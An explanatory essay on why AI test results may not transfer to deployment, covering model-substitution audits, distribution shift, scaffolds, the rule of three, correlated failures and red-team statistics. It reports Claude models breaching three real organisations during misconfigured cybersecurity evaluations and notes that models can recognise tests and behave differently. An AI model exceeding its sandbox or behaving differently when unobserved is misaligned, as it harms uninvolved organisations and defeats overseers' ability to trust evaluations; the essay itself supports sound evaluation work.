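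Mei and colleagues report that the rank-based test and model equality testing had no power against 10% substitution when both were required to accept the same range of honest configurations. The researchers adapted both methods themselves and work for a company with a competing method, so other researchers should repeat the comparison. But the general point seems right, because a test that accepts more honest variation must also miss more dishonest variation.

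How much variation an auditor should accept depends on what the auditor wants to know. For a customer who suspects fraud, a provider's choice of temperature is irrelevant. Someone who wants to rely on a safety test needs a stricter comparison, because a changed temperature or a 4-bit copy can change how often the model refuses. All three 4-bit endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B passed Mei and colleagues' test in nearly every audit. That result is reasonable for a fraud investigation, but it gives no assurance that refusal rates measured on the 16-bit model apply to those endpoints.

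### How many queries an audit needs

Zhang and colleagues' method, IRIS, uses the random strings described above. Before the audit, they collect answers from a trusted endpoint for the claimed model and from possible substitutes, and train a classifier to tell the models' answers apart. An answer that looks too unusual for the claimed model counts as a "tell". The auditor can then work out how many queries to send.

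Suppose a provider sends a fraction e of requests to a substitute, and a substitute's answer is a tell with probability q. Each query then has a probability of eq of producing a tell from the substitute. The probability that m independent queries all fail to do so is (1 − eq)^m, which is at most e^(−eqm), where the first e is the mathematical constant 2.718. To keep the risk of missing the substitution below d, the auditor needs about

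ln(1/d)/(eq)

queries. If 10% of requests go to the substitute and 30% of its answers are tells, eq is 0.03. For a 95% chance of detection, d is 0.05 and ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so the auditor needs 3/0.03 = 100 queries.

A hundred queries are enough only if the claimed model almost never produces a tell itself. To keep false alarms below 5%, it can produce a tell in at most one of every 2,000 answers. If it produces one in every 100, an auditor who raises the alarm at the first tell will accuse an honest provider 63% of the time. Waiting for four tells reduces false alarms to about 2%, but also lowers the chance of detecting a substitution from 95% to about 55%. Raising that chance back to 95% takes roughly 300 queries.

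Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 17 models by mixing real answers from one model into another's. With 80 queries and 30% of answers substituted, it detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. That average covers 218 of the 272 possible pairs. They left out the other 54 because the two models were too hard to tell apart. Many of these pairs were closely related models, which a provider might substitute for each other to save money.

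The formula also assumes that every query is an independent draw. Sticky routing, which assigns each user to one server, breaks this assumption. Suppose 10% of users get a server with the substitute. An auditor who sends 100 queries from one account will then reach the same model every time. She has a 10% chance of being assigned the substitute, in which case she will almost certainly detect it. Her overall chance of detection is therefore about 10% instead of 95%, even though she has sent the right number of queries and the overall share of substituted requests hasn't changed.

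The auditor can restore the 95% by sending one query from each of 100 accounts, if the provider assigns each account to a server separately. Sending ten queries from each of 30 accounts would also work, but would take 300 queries. Opening new accounts may not help if the provider assigns users by region or time of day, so she should vary those as well.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a milder case, in which the provider switched models after an average of 16 queries. With 80 queries and 30% substitution, the detection rate fell from 100% to 77%. The estimate of how many requests went to the substitute was still right on average, but its margin of error was far too narrow, and the interval contained the true share in only 35% of simulations, compared with 92% when the queries were independent. Adjusting the calculation for runs of queries to the same model raised this only to 57%, because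 80 queries contain about five such runs. Sticky routing doesn't increase false alarms, because an honest provider doesn't use a substitute.

The Anthropic misrouting would have been even harder to find this way. It affected 0.8% of requests, so even if 30% of misrouted answers were tells, the formula gives about 1,250 independent queries. The true proportion of tells was probably much lower than 30%, since Anthropic describes the wrong servers as configured for longer texts and doesn't mention a different model.

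Repeating an audit makes a false alarm more likely. If an honest endpoint has a 6.9% chance of failing each audit, it will almost certainly fail at least one weekly audit in a year. An auditor who plans repeated checks should either use a much stricter threshold or choose a test designed for continuous use, which limits the total risk of a false alarm however often the results are checked. Zhang and colleagues found that one such test raised false alarms in 0.45% of runs of up to 200 queries.

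### What only the provider can show

Outside tests can show that an endpoint differs from the reference, but they can't prove that it runs the same weights. A pass means any difference was too small for the test to detect or didn't occur during the audit. A dishonest provider could also recognise requests for random digits and send only those to the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the request inside an ordinary task, and requests from the two methods that use ordinary prompts are already harder to recognise. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

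For closed models such as Claude, outsiders have no trusted copy to run. They can compare the endpoint's answers with those from the same model on another company's cloud, or with answers they saved earlier. In August 2025, comparing Anthropic's service with Vertex AI might have revealed the misrouting. But these comparisons can't reveal a fault that affects both clouds or was already present when the earlier answers were saved.

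Providers could supply better evidence, most simply a log of the weights, software version, settings and server used for each request. Anthropic had no clear way to connect the complaints with its recent changes, and detailed logs would have let its engineers check whether the people complaining had used the same servers. Customers would still have to trust the provider to keep the log honestly.

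A weight hash is a short code calculated from the file of weights. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a customer can compare the hash of the provider's model with that of the model the testers used. Quantisation also changes the hash, even when the provider quantises the model openly and carefully, so the testers have to publish the hash of the exact copy they tested. The hash identifies a file but doesn't show that the server loaded that file for a particular request.

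TOPLOC, a 2025 system that Zhang and colleagues describe, has the provider publish codes calculated from the intermediate values the network computes while producing an answer. Unlike a hash of the weights, these codes tolerate small numerical differences. Someone with the same weights can later repeat the computation and detect a change of model, prompt or number format. The method requires the provider's cooperation, and a checker without access to the weights can't use it.

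With attested hardware, the chip signs a statement of which program and weights it has loaded. This is the strongest evidence of the three, especially against a provider that replaces only a small share of the answers, because the customer can check the statement for every request instead of searching the answers for rare signs of substitution. In the Anthropic case, attestation could have revealed the misrouting if the signed statement had included each server's configuration. It wouldn't have prevented the compiler bug, because the statement would have correctly shown that the chip was running Anthropic's new program, and someone would still have had to discover that the program sometimes discarded the best token.

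## From test conditions to conditions of use

A test result can fail to transfer even when a provider serves exactly the weights that the testers used, on software that gives the same outputs, because real users send different inputs, use the answers differently, and reach the model through different software. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between performance in pre-release tests and in the real world the "evaluation gap".

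### Changed inputs

Distribution shift, a change in the mix of inputs between testing and use, can lower scores even when people try hard to avoid it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to check them. They ran more than 60 existing models on 10,000 new photographs.

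Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. A straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

For the older ResNet-50 weights, with their 76.130%, the formula predicts about 64%.

Chance can't explain the drop, since a score on 10,000 photographs has a margin of error of at most about one point. Each extra point on the old test came with 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. These gains count against the explanation that researchers had spent years picking the models that did best on the old photographs, because the newest models should then have improved little on new ones. Recht and colleagues note that the gains don't rule out a loss of the same size for every model.

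Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were simply harder to classify. Each worker had looked at a grid of candidate photographs and selected those that showed a given object. The researchers made three correctly labeled test sets from the same candidates, each with a different rule for how many workers had to select a photograph.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in accuracy |
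|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most frequently selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed the average score by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the worst and best of nearly all the neural networks tested.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later identified a statistical problem with the matching. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so the measured share who selected it was noisy. If most candidates are unclear, a photograph that seven out of ten workers select is more likely to be an unclear one whose share was too high by chance than a clear one whose share was too low. The new photographs were therefore harder than their measured shares suggested. Correcting for this explained all but about 3.6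 of the 11.7 points.

This correction makes the models look better, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rely on the 76%. An accuracy figure depends on how people selected the photographs, and nobody selects a warehouse camera's images for clarity.

The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the old test was still a good guide to which model was better. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found a similar relationship between old and new scores for many other changes in the data. It was weaker in some cases, including detecting tumours in tissue slides from a different hospital.

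### Equal scores, different behaviour

A ranking can't distinguish between models that have the same score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere.

Suppose that in the training photographs, boats can be recognised equally well by their shape or by the water around them. One network may learn to rely mostly on shape and another mostly on water, and the difference may be due only to the random seed. Their test scores are the same because the test photographs come from the same source and nearly always show boats on water. If a boatyard uses the networks on boats in dry dock, only the one that relies on shape will work.

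D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 points on the ordinary ImageNet test and about 2.4 points on pixelated versions of the images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions, it was only about 0.2 points, although all the copies did badly there. Models with equal test scores can therefore differ greatly under some kinds of shift and very little under others, and results on the ordinary test don't show which.

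A company that retrains its model every month has to repeat any checks it made under its own conditions, because those checks apply to the old weights. The new model may match the old one's test score to a tenth of a point and still fail on inputs the old one handled well.

### Changed users and workflow

Epic, whose software manages patient records in many US hospitals, supplies a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company developed it on data from three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) validated the model externally, meaning they tested the finished model on patients from a place that had no part in its development. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, the AUC was 0.63.

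Of the 38,455 hospital stays in the study, 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Only 12% of these involved sepsis, and the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. Tuning the threshold can trade missed cases for false alarms, but it wouldn't raise the AUC of 0.63, which already covers every possible threshold. The definition of sepsis better explains part of the gap, since Epic had relied on billing codes while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. Leakage may also have raised Epic's figure, if the model's inputs included signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

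A hospital wants an alert to tell it something in time to act, and even the AUC doesn't measure that. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients who hadn't received antibiotics promptly. These are the cases where the alert might have helped, about one in every 38 stays it flagged. A hospital with slower doctors or fewer nurses could get more or less benefit from the same predictions.

With language models, the user also supplies the input. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the scenarios directly identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Many participants left out important symptoms or didn't take up a correct suggestion from the model.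 Benchmarks and simulated patients did not predict these failures.

The participants were acting out scenarios instead of worrying about their own symptoms, and the models dated from 2024. Newer models may generate better questions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single study of this kind as evidence about one configuration of people, task, setting and model version. The same applies to a supplier's successful trial. If experienced doctors made fewer mistakes with last year's model, a hospital still doesn't know how trainees will do with this year's.

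Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. That number is the total number of interactions studied, so on its own it doesn't show how common those answers were.

The same answer can also be safe for one person and unsafe for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three leading models to general questions about health and money. Another language model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, either for a generic user or for a specific person whose profile it could read. The same answers averaged about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable people, such as someone with heavy debts, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

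Kempermann and colleagues then included up to five facts about the person in the question to the model giving advice. This didn't close the gap, whether they chose the facts people said they would mention or those professionals considered most important.

These scores are one model's ratings of risk, and nobody measured actual harm. A rater that has just read about someone's debts and illness may give every answer a lower score. Kempermann and colleagues treat the consistent pattern across three models and two subjects as some evidence that the ratings are reliable, but the same rater produced all of them, so a bias in the rater would also produce a consistent pattern. The study is stronger evidence that a safety score needs a description of the user than it is for the size of the difference.

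### Changed surrounding software

Most safety benchmarks send questions directly to a model, while many products put the model inside a scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether the scaffold changes the scores. He ran six leading models on four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses) and whether a model refuses the right requests. He registered his main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and analysed 60,112 answers. He discarded 2,000 because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

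Each model answered the questions in four configurations:

- Direct: the model receives the question and answers it.
- ReAct: the model can reason in steps and call simple tools, such as a calculator.
- Critic: a second copy of the model reviews the answer for safety and accuracy, and the first may revise it.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer one part each, and a final call combines their answers.

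Overall, 75.9% of direct answers were safe by the benchmarks' own definitions, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. ReAct and the critic were within two points of direct answers, a margin Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce was 7.3 points lower than direct answers, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

A fault in the measurement explains much of that loss. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when the model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 had visible options before the split, but almost none of the calls that answered the parts received any. The final call received the options, but it had to choose among them using answers to questions that didn't include them.

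Gringras checked this on five models by adding the options back to every call for 200 questions on bias and misconceptions. Of the 1,000 answers in each condition, 854 were safe with direct questions, 681 with map-reduce, and 784 with map-reduce and the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered about 60% of the loss overall, 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Llama 4. The added text also told the model to consider the options, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the options from that of the instruction.

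In a separate experiment, Gringras asked five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table leaves out a control set of only ten questions.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share not sycophantic) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
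| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

Most of these differences are as large as the average map-reduce effect or nearly so, and the format can change which model looks best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in multiple-choice form, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic in open-ended form. However, a simple program scored the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The differences therefore reflect changes in both format and scoring, so they don't show that removing the options made the models safer.

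The map-reduce loss held up in the other checks. It was 5.6 points when Claude Opus 4.6, which Gringras had used to build the test software, was excluded, and it remained statistically significant in all 18 variations of his main analysis. Asking a model to reason at length without splitting the question changed scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the loss. The small average losses for ReAct and the critic were no longer statistically significant when Opus was excluded.

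The averages also hide large effects in opposite directions. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but Opus's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The critic's average effect was only 0.8 points, but on bias questions where the passage contained the answer, the critic reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. A reviewer that looks for bias can apparently push a model towards "unknown" even when the passage gives the answer. The answer options were intact here, so losing them can't explain the drop.

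Gringras calculates that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5%. The gap is mostly due to some benchmarks being much harder than others, so it isn't a reason to ignore scaffolds. A developer who has already chosen a model and a task needs to know how the scaffold changes that model's results on that task.

Knowing the type of scaffold isn't enough to predict its effect on accuracy either. With the same model and the same 50 bias questions, Gringras's map-reduce program lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, whose calls could see the original question, lowered it by 4. These samples are small, and none of the scaffolds in the main study could search the web or retrieve documents, as many products do. Developers therefore have to run the safety tests through their own product and read some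 of the intermediate calls to check that the question arrives intact.

### Contexts that are rare in tests and common in use

Testers can also miss a problem because the inputs that cause it hardly ever occur in their tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses this for testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs, and gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contains very little snow. An owner in a snowy region drives in snow on almost every trip.

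If a context makes up a fraction ε of test inputs, the probability that none of m randomly drawn inputs contains it is (1 − ε)^m. For a context that occurs once in 10,000 inputs and a test of 1,000 inputs, this is about 90%. The same calculation applies to an auditor looking for a substitute model.

Suppose the same context makes up 10% of real use. Model A never fails, while Model B fails every time in this context and otherwise gives the same outputs as A. Their failure rates in use are 0% and 10%, but nine times out of ten the tester sees identical results for both. If she then reports 0%, she is wrong by 10 percentage points about B, and if she reports 5% to be cautious, she is wrong by 5 points about each model.

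Srivastava proves that no method of analysing the results can avoid this. For at least one of the two models, the average error is at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m,

where δ is the frequency of the context in use and L is the difference between the failure rates inside and outside it. In the example, δ is 0.1 and L is 1, so the bound is 2.3 percentage points. The true minimum is about twice that, because the tester faces an unavoidable average error of 5 points whenever the context is missing, which is 90% of the time. More random inputs help only slowly, since she would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including the context even once.

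The proof assumes that the tester can't draw inputs from actual use. A tester who knows that customers live in snowy regions can test the car in snow, and then it no longer matters that snow was rare in the old data.

Srivastava also considers testers who choose each input based on earlier results. If the dangerous context is hidden at random, his lower limit on their error is much smaller, about 0.002 points in this example, because such a context is also rare in use on average. To get a dangerous context that is common in use but that even these testers can't find, he has to assume something like a secret key, which is available in use and practically impossible to guess. Such a context is a serious concern if someone may have tampered with the model. For ordinary cases like snow, the result is mainly a reason to find out what users actually do.

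A model's ability to recognise tests creates an extreme version of the same problem. If the model behaves differently whenever it isn't being tested, tests never include the context that matters, and adding more questions of the same kind won't help. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and may then behave differently. They also caution that some of the behaviour seen in experiments may not carry over to real use. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but it is hard to prove that a test is realistic enough, so they should also compare the results with records from real use.

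### When the test reaches the real world

Testers usually run an AI agent in an imitation of the real world, such as a simulated company network, and assume that it cannot reach anything outside. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that this assumption had been false in some of its cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The evaluations were misconfigured, and three models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, had breached three real organisations in incidents going back to April.

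The immediate problem was harm to organisations that had never agreed to take part, but a misconfigured environment also undermines the test result. A score for attacking a simulated network measures how well a model does against defences that the testers chose and understand. If some targets were real, the testers no longer know what the task was or how hard it was. Anyone who re-ran the evaluation with the same configuration could have obtained similar scores and repeated the breach.

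The environment therefore needs its own test. Before an agent runs, someone other than the person who configured the environment should confirm that it has no route to outside systems. During the run, the testers should record every connection, and the run should stop automatically if one leaves the permitted area. These checks can still miss a route that nobody thought to monitor.

### Moving from test to use

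The easiest check is to compare the test inputs with a sample of inputs from the intended setting. A developer can sort both into categories and count how often each occurs. The frequencies in actual use are called the operational profile. For example, a model that gets 95% of clear photographs right and 60% of blurred ones scores 91.5% on a test set in which 10% of the photographs are blurred. If half of the photographs in use are blurred, its expected accuracy is 77.5%. The developer should make the same comparison for users and software by listing who will use the system, what they will do with its answers, and which prompts and tools surround it.

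Reweighting the scores like this works only if the categories capture the differences that affect the scores. Blurred photographs from a factory, for example, may be harder than the blurred ones in the test. A category that occurs in use but has no test cases has no score to reweight, and the method also misses any category that nobody thought to list.

The next check is local validation, in which the organisation tests the complete system on its own cases. A hospital can run a sepsis model silently for some months, without showing anyone the alerts, and then compare its predictions with what happened to the patients. The trial needs to include enough sepsis cases. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, 1,000 hospital stays include about 70 cases, and an estimate that the model detects a third of them has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A silent trial also can't show whether nurses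 will ignore the alerts, or rely on them so much that they stop looking for sepsis themselves.

To find that out, the organisation has to let people use the system, preferably in stages. It might start with one ward or 1% of customers, and expand only if the results stay within limits it set beforehand. Bengio and colleagues list field-testing of this kind as a way to assess a system's performance and impact in a real operating environment. However, the first users are often volunteers who know more about the system and forgive more of its mistakes than later users will. A stage that handles only 1,000 requests will also probably miss a context that occurs once in 10,000, just as a test of that size would.

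Monitoring continues after the last stage, because patients, customers and software all change. It works best when the correct answer eventually becomes known, for example when a delivery arrives late or on time. Often the answer never becomes known, and the organisation has to rely on complaints, which miss any error that users don't notice. A successful warning can also be recorded as a false alarm, as when a doctor treats a flagged patient early and sepsis never develops. If the hospital then raises the alert threshold to reduce false alarms, the model could stop flagging the patients it helped most. To avoid this, the hospital can compare wards that have the alerts with similar wards that don't yet have them, which is easiest to arrange during a staged introduction.

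## What a series of tests without failure shows

A safety test or a silent trial often ends without a failure. This limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this probability is 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms of

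(1 − p)^n = 0.05

gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. If people use the system a million times a day, the test is compatible with up to about 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, but the test can't show that.

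The rule rests on three assumptions:

- The runs are independent, so each one is a fresh chance to see a failure.
- The inputs follow the operational profile, so each kind of input is as common in the test as in use.
- The system in use is the one that passed the test.

The second assumption fails if a context that is common in use was missing from the test, like the snow in the earlier example.

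Suppose the 3,000 runs came from 300 prompts with ten answers each, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.8. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the runs are equivalent to about 3,000/8.2 = 366 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 0.8%, which allows for more than 8,000 failures a day.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this correction a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own failure rate. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 0.6%. A tester can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures, because all the results are the same, so the 0.8 has to come from an earlier test in which some runs failed. A tester without such an estimate can count each prompt once, which gives a safe bound of 3/300, or 1%.

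### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers ran into this limit decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this requirement isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

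Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system that may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours. A tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and one with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. By the rule of three, showing that the system meets the requirement would take three times as long, even if it never failed during the test.

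They also asked whether developers could save time by extrapolating from earlier repairs. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

These times are so long partly because the system receives ten inputs a second and the test runs no faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. Many uses of language models are closer to this case, because developers can run thousands of tests at once. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes three million independent runs without a failure, which may be affordable if the answers are short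 and a program can grade them. This is much less realistic if an expert has to read every answer, or if each run is an agent working for several hours.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which represents a person's uncertainty as probabilities and updates them with evidence. In their model, someone who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An engineer who gives a system a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, after testing it for only 1,000, must have been nearly that confident before the test.

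According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that don't allow a plant's designers to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the designers have to make the plant safe by other means, such as a separate shutdown mechanism. The British approach seems better, because it doesn't depend on a failure rate that nobody can check.

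### Programs that fail together

Redundancy might reduce the testing needed to show that a system rarely fails. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. The developers would then only need to test each version enough to show a failure rate of one in a million.

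Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether failures are independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

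Some programmers made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but these programmers forgot one of the two cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that versions can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each version then has a failure rate of 0.5%. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times as often.

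Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. A recent repeat with AI programmers supports the original result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of the million further inputs, 429 caused at least two programs to fail, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

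Using different programming languages barely helped. Shape of Code counts 426 inputs on which at least two Pascal programs failed, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. If these counts and the total of 429 are right, at least 416 inputs caused two or more programs to fail in each of the three languages.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought the specification wasn't to blame for the common faults they found. If the specification is at fault, a developer gains more by clarifying it than by adding another model.

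Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs and a group of three failed on 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. Ron and colleagues reasonably conclude that the technique is useful. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs, so multiplying the members' failure rates does not give a group's reliability.

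Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern on 224 programming problems with 12 models. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt.

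### Second opinions from language models

Developers often ask one language model to check another's answers, or take a vote among several. Both methods work much less well if the models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors. A developer who replaces a weak reviewer model with a strong one may therefore get fewer mistakes from the reviewer overall, but a larger share of them will be mistakes the reviewed model also makes.

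In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting because the weakest models' votes counted as much as the best models'. Even so, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would score about 95% if their errors were independent. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which model was right.

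*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while the correlation typically reported for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the design-effect formula, three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts, compared with about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2.

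Some of that correlation would appear with any forecasters. If three people each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three are wrong by 70 points, even if they reasoned well and independently. The human figures come from earlier research, so one set of questions may also have been less predictable than the other. The comparison would be stronger if people and models had answered the same questions.

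The value of a safety check depends mainly on how often the reviewer catches the mistakes that the first model actually makes. Suppose the first model gives dangerous advice in 1% of its answers, and the reviewer misses 10% of dangerous answers in a general test. If the reviewer also misses 10% of the first model's dangerous answers, 0.1% of all answers will be dangerous and get through. If it misses 60% of them, 0.6% will. The developer should therefore test the reviewer on real mistakes by the first model, identified by people or another reliable method.

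Shared blind spots also weaken the rule of three, which covers only failures that the grader detects. If an automatic grader detects half of all failures, 3,000 tests with no detected failure put the upper bound on the true failure rate at 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Adding a second grader that misses the same half leaves the bound at 0.2%, however often the two agree.

### What red-team tests can establish

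In red teaming, testers try to make a model produce harmful answers. Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, sets three conditions for applying the result of such a test to a deployed model. The test must be large enough to detect the differences that matter. Its inputs must be representative of those the deployed model receives. The result must also hold beyond the particular wording tested. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request must also refuse it when it is phrased in the past tense or in another language.

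For the first condition, Kaur calculated how likely a model with a given rate of harmful answers is to produce none during a test.

| True rate of harmful answers | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The column for 520 prompts corresponds to AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A result with no failures is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would produce that result more often than not. If AdvBench is the only evidence, the developer can claim only that the failure rate is below about 0.57% for requests like those in the set.

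Showing that a new model is safer than an old one can take thousands of prompts. Kaur calculated the power of eight test suites, meaning their chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a version of SafetyBench with 2,100, and was 22.6% for AdvBench. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

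These percentages describe sample sizes at an assumed rate of harm, so they aren't a ranking of the suites. XSTest, for example, measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The calculation also treats the two models' results as independent. A paired comparison could need fewer prompts if the models tend to fail on the same ones.

Kaur argues that critics underrate safety benchmarks, and that above a certain rate of harm a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is easy to misread, because at these rates a single failure is also evidence of safety, only weaker. In a test of 520 prompts, a failure rate of 1% would produce about five failures and a rate of 0.5% between two and three, so a single failure favours the lower rate by about seven to one.

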